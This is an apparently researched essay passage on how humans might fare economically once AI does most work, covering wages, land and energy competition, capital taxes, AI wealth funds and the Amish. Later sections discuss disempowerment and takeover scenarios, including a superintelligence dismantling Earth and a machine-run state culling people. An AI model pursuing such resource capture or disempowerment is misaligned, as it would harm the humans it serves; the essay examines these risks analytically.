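In the first case above, the wage halves while the rent on land (the price of using it for a year) rises about 500-fold. A worker can therefore rent only a thousandth as much land with a year's pay as before. Better technology does not change this, because a higher A raises wages and rents by the same proportion. A worker who could once rent 100 hectares of farmland with a year's pay can now rent a tenth of a hectare, about half the cropland the world uses per person today. People would need technology that grows the same food on much less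 land, or some income besides wages.

Restrepo, Smith and Barnett disagree more about what will run short than about how wages work. Restrepo accepts that the argument for higher wages fails if the economy also depends on other resources in fixed supply. Smith names energy as the danger. Barnett agrees that wages could hold up while technology improves quickly. People could live on their wages if chips stay scarce and land and energy stay cheap, even as labour's share of income shrinks to almost nothing. But wages could fall below subsistence, even in a very rich economy, if chips become plentiful and AI takes up the land and energy that people need.

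### Work that people value because a person did it

Some work might escape the ceiling because buyers want a human to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom no amount of compute can replace because sport matters to people for its human struggle and achievement. Restrepo doubts that many jobs are like this, and imagines an AI system that is always available, tireless and perfectly informed about the patient. Few people would insist on a human therapist instead, or deny a sick child a better AI doctor to keep the human touch. The difference seems to be whether people are paying for a result, such as a cure, or for a person to do the work.

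Computers have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s, yet people still follow human tournaments and sponsors still pay for them. But few players make a living from prizes, because millions of people can watch the same game. A wedding singer or a hairdresser can serve only a few customers at a time, so such work could employ many more people.

Experiments also find a preference for human work. In studies by Christoph Fuchs and two co-authors, published in 2015, people found products more attractive when they were labeled handmade, particularly as gifts for someone they loved. In 2023, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-made pictures and told them that humans had made some of them. People rated those pictures as more beautiful and worth more. The preference depended on the label, so a seller could pass off AI work as human unless somebody checked. These experiments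 don't show what people would do if the human version cost a hundred times as much.

The buyers would also need money. If the people of a town own no part of the AI economy and sell only to each other, they can pay one another for haircuts and concerts, but they earn nothing from outside to buy grain with. The Efe could get part of their food from farmers because the farmers wanted meat. Unless AI systems come to want things that humans make, the outside money has to come from people who own AI or from governments that tax it.

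If those buyers were rich enough, a small part of their spending could support a lot of people. Suppose owners of AI received $1,000 trillion a year, several times the world's current output, and spent 4% of it on human work. That would pay four billion workers $10,000 each. Thompson and colleagues point out that people spend more on entertainment, health care and education as they get richer, so the share might well be higher. But these workers would depend on the tastes of people who could do without their work, and whether $10,000 was enough to live on would again depend on the price of food and housing.

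### Employment in 2026

So far, AI has not put large numbers of people out of work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, and its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

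Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. In data to July 2025, this gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they use it more to support their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Young workers have also fared worse in jobs that rely on knowledge that both people and AI systems can learn from textbooks and written procedures.

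Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs, and it has continued to widen long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Most of that discrepancy is in education, health care and public administration, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary.

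The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that others have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so if hiring weakened earlier in 2022, AI was probably not the only cause.

Other studies find little or no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three from 2025 that found no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of workers in eleven exposed occupations with official records of their pay and hours, and found that chatbots had made no significant difference to either. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI systems could do much less than they can now.

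Restrepo's ceiling should eventually lower pay in jobs that AI can do cheaply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such change in base pay, which excludes bonuses and company shares. One likely reason is that AI can still do only part of most jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee.

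## Could humans live on what they own or are given?

Retired people often live on investments, a state pension and help from relatives, although no employer wants their work. If wages fell below the cost of food, most other people would have to live similarly. Humans would then depend on an AI economy that could easily do without them. A population can survive dependence, as the Casiguran Agta have for decades since they lost their independence.

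Income without work can come from property, the state or charity. Shareholders and landlords get paid because courts will enforce their claims. A state pension is safe as long as voters support it and governments have to listen to voters. Charity depends on the donor's goodwill, and recipients can't sue for it or vote for more. All three could fail together, since a government that no longer has to listen to voters can also ignore the courts and seize a charity's money.

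### A growing fortune and a shrinking share

Suppose an AI economy grows 20% a year. Human owners also earn 20% a year on their wealth, but they spend a quarter of that income, so their wealth grows only 15%. The table shows what happens to them as a group.

| Years | Size of the economy | Owners' wealth | Owners' share, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 times larger | 4 times larger | 65% |
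| 25 | 95 times | 33 times | 35% |
| 50 | 9,100 times | 1,084 times | 12% |
| 100 | 83 million times | 1.2 million times | 1.4% |

If humans owned 90% of everything at the start, they would own about 11% after 50 years but be over a thousand times richer.

The smaller share does no harm when people buy things that factories can make more of. If the price of a medicine stays the same, the owners can buy 1,084 times as much of it. But the supply of land is fixed, so if buyers keep spending the same fraction of their income on it, its price rises as fast as the economy, 9,100-fold in 50 years. Savings that could buy eight hectares of farmland at the start would buy less than one at the end, even after growing 1,084-fold. Families who already own a field can keep it, but those who rent, or who hold shares or cash, can afford less and less land.

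*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two such outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich but direct less and less of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The owners in the table could end up in either position, depending on how much land and energy they need to survive.

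### Why owners might fall behind

Spending is only one reason human owners might lose ground. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares them to Europe's landed aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowners had most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they lost their dominance, even in countries where nobody took their land by force. Most of the growth came from factories, railways and other new businesses, and many of their founders started with a small loan and reinvested their profits.

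An investor can buy a fund that tracks large listed companies, but no fund tracks every start-up. If newcomers took 1% of the economy from existing owners in each round of growth, the original owners would still have about half of it after 69 rounds. If newcomers took half each time, the original owners would have less than 1% after seven. The essay suggests, as a guess, that the second case is closer to how economies work now. In an AI economy, the newcomers might include AI systems that trade and invest for themselves. Owners could also lose control before they lost their shares, because managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would widen that gap.

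One reader objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that people notice the royal families that survived and forget the others, a survivorship bias that also affects the forager record. A better objection is that aristocrats fell behind because industrialists worked for themselves, whereas AI systems that reliably worked for their owners could find the best new businesses and invest the owners' money in them. How fast the human share shrinks therefore depends partly on whether developers can make AI systems loyal. Even without such loyalty, according to the essay, people could live far better than they do now, much as a modestly rich family today lives more comfortably than a medieval lord did.

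### Most people own very little

Most people own very little capital. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that, of the shares in listed companies held by American households, the richest 1% own 54%, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the poorest half own 1%.

Imagine a town of 100 households with the same pattern of ownership, whose shares pay $10 million a year in total. The average is $100,000 per household, but the richest household gets $5.4 million, the next nine get about $433,000 each, the next forty get $15,000 each, and the other fifty get an average of $2,000. Many of those fifty would get nothing, since 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

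Trammell and Patel expect these gaps to widen once machines can do all the work. Until now, the growth of capital has partly corrected the inequality it caused. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as capital grew, its owners earned less on each unit and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as their numbers grew. The rich also save more than the poor and can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. These companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and ordinary houses contribute nothing to an AI economy.

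Countries that own little also have weak prospects. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, mainly by importing equipment that made their workers more productive. Importing equipment would no longer help them if machines could run without workers. Some could live on oil or minerals, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have.

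People can also lose property by using it up. Hungry people may have little choice, like the San who ate the sheep and goats that farmers gave them. An heir who spends a fortune today can still get a job, but in a fully automated economy the heir's family might never recover. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people spend their assets. Such a limit would protect owners' grandchildren by giving the owners less control over their property.

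### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich and especially high rates on large inheritances. They think full automation would make redistribution easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. But higher returns would also make the tax easier to avoid, because investors could shift their capital between countries faster by reinvesting profits. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then puts all new profits into the other. At a 5% return, it takes about eight years for the second country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year.

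Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that such a tax would hurt the people it is meant to help, at least while they still earn wages. If savers want to keep 5% a year and the government takes half of their profits, they will only pay for projects that earn at least 10%. Nobody builds a factory that would have earned 8%, and the people who would have worked there earn less. An agreement between all countries would not solve this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it. Albrecht also doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. That would require investment to stay profitable however much capital there was, even though AI hardware quickly goes out of date.

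The objection to the tax is strong when people live mainly on wages, but weaker once they live mainly on transfers, because a smaller economy that supports everyone is better for them than a larger one that doesn't. Taxes on spending or land would discourage investment less. But a land tax can't raise more than the land earns, and a spending tax would let ownership become ever more concentrated.

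Compensating workers displaced by AI may be hardest early on. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI replaces some workers while others help to build it. If a single company sells the AI, its profits are at first too small to compensate the displaced workers, even if the government taxes those profits heavily. The government therefore also has to tax the people who build AI, whose wages rise faster than the economy. Later the company's profits grow enough to keep the displaced workers at their old standard of living.

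### Proposals to share ownership

In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the public part-owner of the largest AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax of 50%, which companies with AI sales of more than $200 million a year would pay in shares. A public fund would keep the shares and use its votes to block decisions that would harm people, such as those likely to cause widespread job losses. The senator's office says the fund would be worth about $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Paying out 5% of that each year would give every American a little over $1,000.

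To pay $20,000 each, the fund would have to be worth about $140 trillion. It could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not yet make a profit. The payments would go only to Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people. If most future growth came from companies that did not exist yet, a fund holding only today's companies would fall behind like the landowners.

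The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, but the idea behind it has wider support. Roll Call reports that President Trump has spoken of giving the public "pieces" of the companies, and that OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments would probably have to support a large part of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has proposed a national AI dividend fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may also want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owns half of a company loses money when it regulates it strictly.

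These plans would share out companies or their profits. A government could instead give each person a right to a certain amount of compute, to use or rent out. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a fixed level however much compute there is. If a unit earned $4,000 a year, a right to five units would pay $20,000 a year. But that fixed income would buy less and less land as the economy grew, whereas a right to a fixed percentage of all compute would pay more as the total increased. Giving people the chips themselves would not work for long. Albrecht thinks the most advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year, which would leave a chip with about a sixth of its value after five years.

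Each design must also specify whether people may sell their share. People who can sell it may lose it permanently in one bad year. If they can't, someone else manages it, as Sanders's seven-member board would, and they depend on that manager to keep paying them.

### Would a state look after people it did not need?

Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and companies make what people want because workers have money to spend. States have relied on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reliance has done more than elections to keep states serving their people, and that it would fade as AI took over the work.

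Suppose a vaccination programme costs $10 billion, and healthier people work more and pay an extra $15 billion in taxes. Even a government that cared nothing for its people would pay for the programme. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes, the same programme might bring in $100 million. The government would then pay for it only if it wanted people to be healthy, or if voters could remove it from office.

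States funded by oil revenue have had a similar choice for decades. Political scientists call them "rentier states", and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes can be less attentive to them. Payments to citizens can make the imbalance worse, because the government can threaten to end them, whereas a government that depends on taxes has to worry that its people will stop producing.

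Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but AI systems that replaced them might not. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives the example of Japan's samurai, who lost their place in society once conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat them. Carvalho argues that rich countries built welfare states to prevent the socialist revolutions that industrialisation threatened to cause. Elites who needed neither workers nor soldiers would have no such reason to support a basic income, and might undo earlier reforms such as public education. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

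Welfare states support many people who don't work. Most pensioners have worked, though, and most workers expect to grow old, so pensions are partly a bargain among people who work at different times. People with severe disabilities from birth are a better test of whether states support people whose work they don't need, because some never work or pay income tax. Rich democracies support them anyway, which is hard to explain by the need for workers alone. But they are a small part of the population, and many have relatives who work and vote. If nobody's work were needed, support for everyone would have to depend on votes and goodwill.

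Laws can also outlast the interests that produced them. By Carvalho's own account, welfare states kept growing long after governments had built them to prevent revolution. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one while saving much of the income in a public fund. This suggests that good institutions can survive large unearned income. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so its example can't show whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed its people.

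Trammell and Patel suggest that people whose work nobody needs could also gain a say in how laws are made because they may still be able to do a lot of damage. In a comment on the essay, a researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that biological weapons mainly endanger people, so they would threaten a state less the more it ran on machines. The researcher added that if people could threaten such a state, it would have a reason to reduce their numbers. San raids on the Cape colony similarly led the government to let commandos kill every San they met.

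How soon this would matter depends on how fast AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A long interruption would give people time to strengthen the institutions that protect them while people are still needed as workers and soldiers.

### What patronage gave foragers

Farmers who acted as patrons fed foragers when hunting failed and spoke up for them with officials, but the foragers lost some control over their lives as a result. The Efe had to camp within reach of a village, and some farmers kept the Agta from growing their own food so that the Agta would keep working cheaply. People living on transfers from an AI economy might face similar conditions. A government or donor could decide where they lived or how many children it would support, and they could hardly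 refuse.

Foragers had some leverage over their patrons, however, because farmers wanted their meat and labour and hoped to collect what the foragers owed them. People whose labour was worth nothing would have no such leverage. The owners of AI might turn them away, much as many later settlers declined to form lasting partnerships with the Agta.

Charity would be cheap for the owners of a very rich economy. Giving eight billion people $10,000 each a year would cost $80 trillion, or 8% of an income of $1,000 trillion. If that income grew a hundredfold, the same gifts would take 0.08% of it. A charitable foundation could pay for them without shrinking. American law requires most foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year, and one that earned 20% could do so and still grow by about 15%. But $10,000 would buy less food if the price of land rose with the economy, and recipients could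 not make the donors give more.

When a patron failed to help them, Efe families could turn to the forest, other villagers or relatives elsewhere. Humans could protect themselves similarly by owning shares in several countries, drawing on more than one source of public support and keeping some land for growing food. People who lived entirely on one government's payments would have to hope that another country would take them in if the payments stopped.

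## Would an AI economy leave humans the land and energy to live on?

Dividends and public payments can feed people only if somebody grows the food, which takes land, sunlight and fresh water. Solar panels also need land and sunlight, and many data centres use water for cooling.

### What an AI economy needs

Data centres need electricity, chips, a site and a way to get rid of heat, and the factories that make their equipment need minerals such as copper. People can live without advanced chips, and a data centre can stand on bare rock, but people and data centres both use electricity. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' consumption at 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025 and projects 950 in 2030. The 2025 figure was 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the agency, and the 2030 figure is slightly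 more than Japan uses today.

The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Data centres still used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, because people used AI more and for tasks that need more energy. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

Data centres can afford to outbid households for this electricity. An H100 chip cost $3.28 an hour to rent in the iNews24 report. It draws a little over a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, so at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses 3 or 4 cents' worth of electricity an hour. A tenfold rise in the electricity price would add about 30 cents an hour, a tenth of the rent, but would add $270 to the monthly bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month.

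Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. Evaporating water is a cheap way to remove it, and each litre carries off about 0.7 kilowatt-hours. A 100-megawatt data centre that relied on evaporation alone would use about 1.3 million cubic metres of water a year. At 5,000 cubic metres per hectare, that would irrigate about 250 hectares of crops, enough to feed more than a thousand people. Data centres, unlike crops, can manage with much less water if operators cool them with fans and sealed pipes, which take more electricity.

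Heat would also limit an economy that ran on fusion and needed little land for power, though computers could work on a much hotter planet than people could farm on. If machines used roughly 330 times as much electricity as the world does now, they would release 1% as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. That heat would directly warm the planet by a little under 1°C, and melting ice and extra water vapour would add to the warming.

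### A field of crops or a field of panels

The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Suppose a developer covers half of such a plot with solar panels and leaves the rest for gaps and access. Ordinary panels turn about 20% of the light that reaches them into electricity. In a fairly sunny region, that light averages about 200 watts per square metre, counting nights and cloudy days. The plot then produces

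1,000 m² × 200 W/m² × 20% = 40 kilowatts

or about 350,000 kilowatt-hours a year. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so land that feeds one person could supply machines with as much energy as 400 bodies use.

At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a low wholesale price, the electricity is worth about $10,500 a year. Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026) gives the average rent for American cropland as $160 an acre. That comes to $79 for the plot, so the electricity would sell for about 130 times the rent.

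Most of that money would go toward the panels. The plot holds 200 kilowatts of them, measured at full sun. If they cost $1 per watt to install and last 25 years, and the developer borrows at 5%, they cost about $14,200 a year and the project loses money. At 50 cents per watt, they cost $7,100 a year and leave about $3,400, before maintenance, to pay for the land, which is 43 times the farm rent. A well-paid worker could pay that much for the land that grows their food, but a family of five would need $17,000 a year for its land alone, far more than most of the world's families earn.

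### Why developers don't buy up the farms

Nobody yet needs as much electricity as solar panels on half of the world's cropland would produce, which is about 2.8 million terawatt-hours a year, nearly 90 times what the world now uses. All the data centres that the IEA expects in 2030 could run on 540,000 hectares, or 0.03% of the world's cropland, with panels covering half of that area. Equipment shortages also slow the growth of data centres. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging among the bottlenecks.

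How long farmland stays safe depends on how fast demand grows. The table starts from data centres' electricity consumption in 2025 and assumes all their power comes from panels like those in the example. The slowest growth rate is the IEA's projection to 2030, and the 50% rate is how fast AI-focused data centres' consumption grew in 2025.

| Yearly growth in data centres' power use | Years until they need all the world's cropland | Extra years if they fill an equal area of desert first |
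|---|---|---|
| 14% | 64 | 5 |
| 50% | 21 | 2 |
| 100% | 12 or 13 | 1 |

Growth could stop long before then, and nuclear power or more efficient chips would delay that point. But if demand keeps doubling, extra land adds little time. A desert as large as all the world's fields would add only the time demand takes to double once.

Poor farmland can be excellent solar land. Deserts have little rain for crops and few clouds to shade panels. Farmland could therefore be a refuge for humans until the deserts fill up with solar panels, as the Rhine–Meuse wetlands were for foragers whose farming neighbours preferred drier soil.

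Cheap land is only a small part of the desert's appeal. Martin (2026), in *U.S. Farmland Values Reach New Record High in 2026*, gives the average rent for pasture as $16.50 an acre and names Nevada and New Mexico among the states with the cheapest farmland. Putting the example's panels on pasture instead of cropland would save $71 a year, or 0.02 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the desert gets 25% more sunlight than the farm, the panels would produce power there for 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 2.0 cents, a saving about twenty times as large. But if carrying the power to its users costs more than the 0.4 cents saved, building on a nearby field is cheaper.

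Farmland would lose this protection once the good desert sites ran out, or once it became too slow or expensive to build power lines to them. People could still keep their fields by outbidding the developers or by banning panels on cropland. Barnett's argument about fixed resources suggests that outbidding them would get harder as the AI economy grew.

### Competition in 2026

Data centres have already raised the cost of electricity in parts of the United States. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available in a future year. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), the price for each megawatt rose from $28.92 a day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for the following year and $325.00 for 2028/29. Temporary caps stopped it from going higher. The report attributes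 the increase to growing demand and investors' reluctance to build power plants when they can't tell how many more data centres will be built or how PJM will change its rules.

PJM's independent market monitor links nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). These charges are only part of the cost of electricity. PJM's total wholesale costs rose 46%, to $56.7 billion, in the part of 2026 covered by *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026). Data centres accounted for 9% of that total, or about $5 billion, while the total rose by about $18 billion, so they probably explain only some of the increase.

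*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modelled what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 data centres they had announced, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, households' costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two thirds of this came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission lines. The increase fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants near the data centres, and rose to 1.87 cents when data centres did not share the cost of transmission.

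*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) found that electricity prices rose by a smaller percentage in American states with more new data centres. But comparing states is a poor way to measure how data centres affect prices, because companies may have chosen states where power was cheap and likely to stay cheap. The IEA accepts that data centres can raise prices where supply is tight, but says they can lower prices where power plants stand partly idle, because more customers then share the fixed costs.

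AI companies also compete with phone buyers for memory chips. The IEA reports a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Memory makers can use much of the same factory space to make memory for AI chips or for phones, so the shortage can make phones more expensive too. New factories can eventually end this shortage because memory, unlike land, can be manufactured.

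Competition for land is still mild. In *Communities Should Balance Growth with Land Preservation* (The Farmer's Exchange, 2026), Zippy Duvall, president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, lists solar projects, data centres, housing and other businesses as competitors for farmland. Duvall adds that landlords who do not farm own nearly four fifths of rented farmland, so tenant farmers often have no say in whether the owner leases their fields to a developer. Data centres may have affected rents near particular sites, but they have not pushed up the national average for cropland, which fell by $1 an acre in 2026.

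### The rest of the Sun's light

Space has far more energy than the Earth, so some people expect a very advanced AI economy to leave the Earth alone. Solar panels in orbit could receive about 1,360 watts per square metre almost without interruption, nearly seven times the average in the example. At 20% efficiency and 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity from one square metre would be worth about $61 a year. If a square metre of panel and its supports weighs two kilograms and lasts ten years, launching it pays only if launch costs less than about $300 per kilogram, even before counting interest and the computers that would use the power.

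Sparing farmland adds little to the financial case for putting solar panels in space, since the land for one square metre of panels rents for about 8 cents a year. An AI economy might therefore cover a lot of farmland before moving into space became cheaper. It would also have to build the first rockets and factories on Earth.

In the long run, the Earth's share of the Sun's energy is tiny. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius is the distance *d* from the Sun to the Earth, about 150 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc of radius *R*, about 6,400 kilometres. Its share is

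πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = about 4.5 parts in ten billion

Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* argues that the Sun's size alone will not protect humans. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the light that reaches Earth, and would lose only 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Likewise, a superintelligence would have no reason to give up even that little energy unless it wanted at least a little to spare Earth.

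Readers replied that Arnault has given large sums to charity, by one estimate about $100 million. Yudkowsky accepts that rich people pay for things they care about, but his example concerns an AI that has no interest in humans. Another reader thought the comparison was poor because humans would be asking to keep something they already had, and most people find that easier to grant than a request for money.

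A stronger reply, which one reader attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that a superintelligence might care about humans slightly, and that this could be enough. If an AI economy that used all the Sun's energy set aside one trillionth of it for people, each of eight billion people would have about 48 kilowatts, roughly twenty times what people use now across all forms of energy. But leaving a gap in the collectors so that sunlight could reach Earth would mean giving up about 450 times the energy set aside. Slight concern might therefore keep people alive in artificial habitats while the AI economy used up the Earth.

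Even that would depend on what the AI cared about. One reader imagined an AI willing to pay $1 for a person's survival while the economy took the Earth apart. Air and food would then be expensive manufactured goods, and $1 would not buy enough to keep the person alive. An AI might also care about some distorted idea of human happiness that few people would choose for themselves. The essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* guesses that even if superintelligence is somewhat nice, most biological humans will die or die out within 10 to 80 years unless developers first make it very robustly safe.

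Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether an AI would have any concern for humans that its developers had not reliably instilled, not about how much energy the Sun provides. Training on human writing might produce some such concern, but developers cannot yet be sure it would last.

### Could people keep an economy of their own?

If people couldn't compete with the AI economy, they might try to live apart from it, farming their own land and trading mainly with each other. The closest living example is the Amish, a Christian group in North America. Most belong to Old Order churches, whose members travel by horse and buggy and don't connect their homes to the electricity grid. Their neighbours, who use tractors and factories, have been more productive than the Amish for about a century.

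The Amish population has still grown. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that it rose from about 318,390 in 2017 to 421,200 in June 2026, and that it doubles about every 20 years. In the year to June 2026, the Amish founded 43 new settlements, and no existing ones dissolved.

Large families explain most of this growth. Yu (2026), in *Q&A*, interviews Cory Anderson, whose study covered about 90% of the Amish population. Anderson found that Amish women have 6.1 children on average, compared with 1.5 nationally, and that about 85% of people born Amish stay, so an average of about five children per woman remain Amish. Only 154 outsiders have joined in the last 70 or 80 years. The Amish persist as a separate society with a good deal of control over their own affairs, which the Agta did not achieve.

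However, the Amish trade extensively with outsiders. They sell furniture, farm produce and building work, and buy steel, cloth, fuel and hospital care. They also use this income to buy land and pay property taxes. If machines could make equally good furniture for a hundredth of the price, the Amish would have to rely on customers who wanted furniture made by people.

The Amish need the money because their population grows and the supply of land does not. Cheap, fertile farmland is one of the main reasons they start new settlements. American cropland averaged $3,350 an acre in 2012 and $6,020 in 2026, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Land Values 2026 Summary*. Part of that rise is general inflation. In Ohio, one of the three states where most Amish live, the average is $10,100. An Ohio couple with an 80-acre farm and three children who each want a farm that size must buy another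 160 acres, which would cost about $1.6 million. Many Amish now work in carpentry, construction and small workshops instead of farming.

The Amish also depend on exemptions from other people's laws. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled in Wisconsin v. Yoder that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Leaving school then keeps teenagers at home and at work among other Amish, which probably helps explain why so many stay in the community. In 1965 Congress let self-employed Amish opt out of Social Security, the public pension system, because their churches look after old or sick members.

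### Who would hold the boundary?

A separate human economy would be hard to maintain because its members could gain by trading with outsiders. For example, a farmer might pay a local weaver 50 kilograms of grain for a coat that an AI economy could make for the value of one kilogram. The farmer would be better off buying from the AI economy, but the weaver would lose a customer.

This could happen only if the AI economy bought something from the community in return. If it had no use for the community's grain, coats or labour, the farmer would have no way to pay for the cheap coat, and the weaver would keep the work. People whose products were worthless to outsiders could go on trading with each other as before.

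But they could lease out their land. Using the solar example's figures, a farmer could lease the land that feeds one person for up to $3,400 a year, compared with $79 in farm rent. The solar rent would buy plenty of imported food and clothing at today's prices. The farmer's family would gain, but its neighbours would lose its harvest and its business. People who owned no land would have nothing to lease and fewer people to work for. If 1% of the remaining land left the community each year, half would be gone after 69 years, even if every family had made a sensible bargain.

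The community could forbid members to sell or lease land to outsiders, or own the land jointly so that no family could sell it alone. It could also ban imports that would put local workers out of work. These rules would cost members more as the AI economy grew, because the rent they turned down would rise and the goods they did without would become cheaper.

Amish churches deal with such temptations by setting rules on technology and dress and shunning baptised members who persistently break them. Losing the company of family and friends is a severe penalty for someone who wants to stay Amish, but less so for someone who has decided to leave. Amish families also generally own their farms privately, so a church can discourage a sale to outsiders, but a court would uphold the sale.

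Property taxes could force people to sell land they want to keep. If the value of an $800,000 farm rose fortyfold, a 1% property tax would rise from $8,000 to $320,000 a year, more than a family could earn by farming it. American states generally let farmers pay tax on what their land is worth for farming, which can be much less than a developer would pay for it. A human community would need a similar rule, and the government that granted it would give up the extra revenue.

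The Amish religion forbids defending land by force, so the Amish rely on American police and courts, as some foragers rely on states to protect their legal reserves. The United States gives up little by protecting the Amish, since they are about 0.1% of its population and pay most taxes. Protecting enough cropland to feed eight billion people would cost far more. At $3,400 a year for each person's land, whoever protected it would have to turn down about $27 trillion a year in rent, or prevent others from collecting it. That would be 2.7% of an economy that produced $1,000 trillion a year, but if the price of land rose as fast as the economy grew, the share would not shrink.

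## Would humans remain a separate population or be absorbed?

About 15% of people born Amish leave, and the Amish keep growing only because they have such large families. A group with smaller families could disappear through such departures even if nobody took its land or harmed its members. Terashima recorded this kind of absorption in Andiri, where Balese farmers supplied much of the Efe foragers' food and married many Efe women.

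### How Efe women became Balese wives

In 1985, the 50 married Balese men of Andiri had 60 wives, 17 of whom were Efe. No Balese women had Efe husbands. Many of the villagers' fathers had also married Efe women, so the practice was at least a generation old.

An Efe man usually obtains a wife by giving a kinswoman to the bride's family in exchange or by paying a bride-price. If he can do neither, he may ask a Balese man, most likely his trading partner, to pay for him. In return, he owes that man his first daughter. She lives in the camp until she is about ten, then moves to the village, where the Balese man brings her up as his own. Most of these girls marry Balese men. The man who raised the girl then receives a bride-price, which makes up for the one he paid for her mother, but he may get nothing if she marries an Efe man. The Balese apply the same rule to each other.

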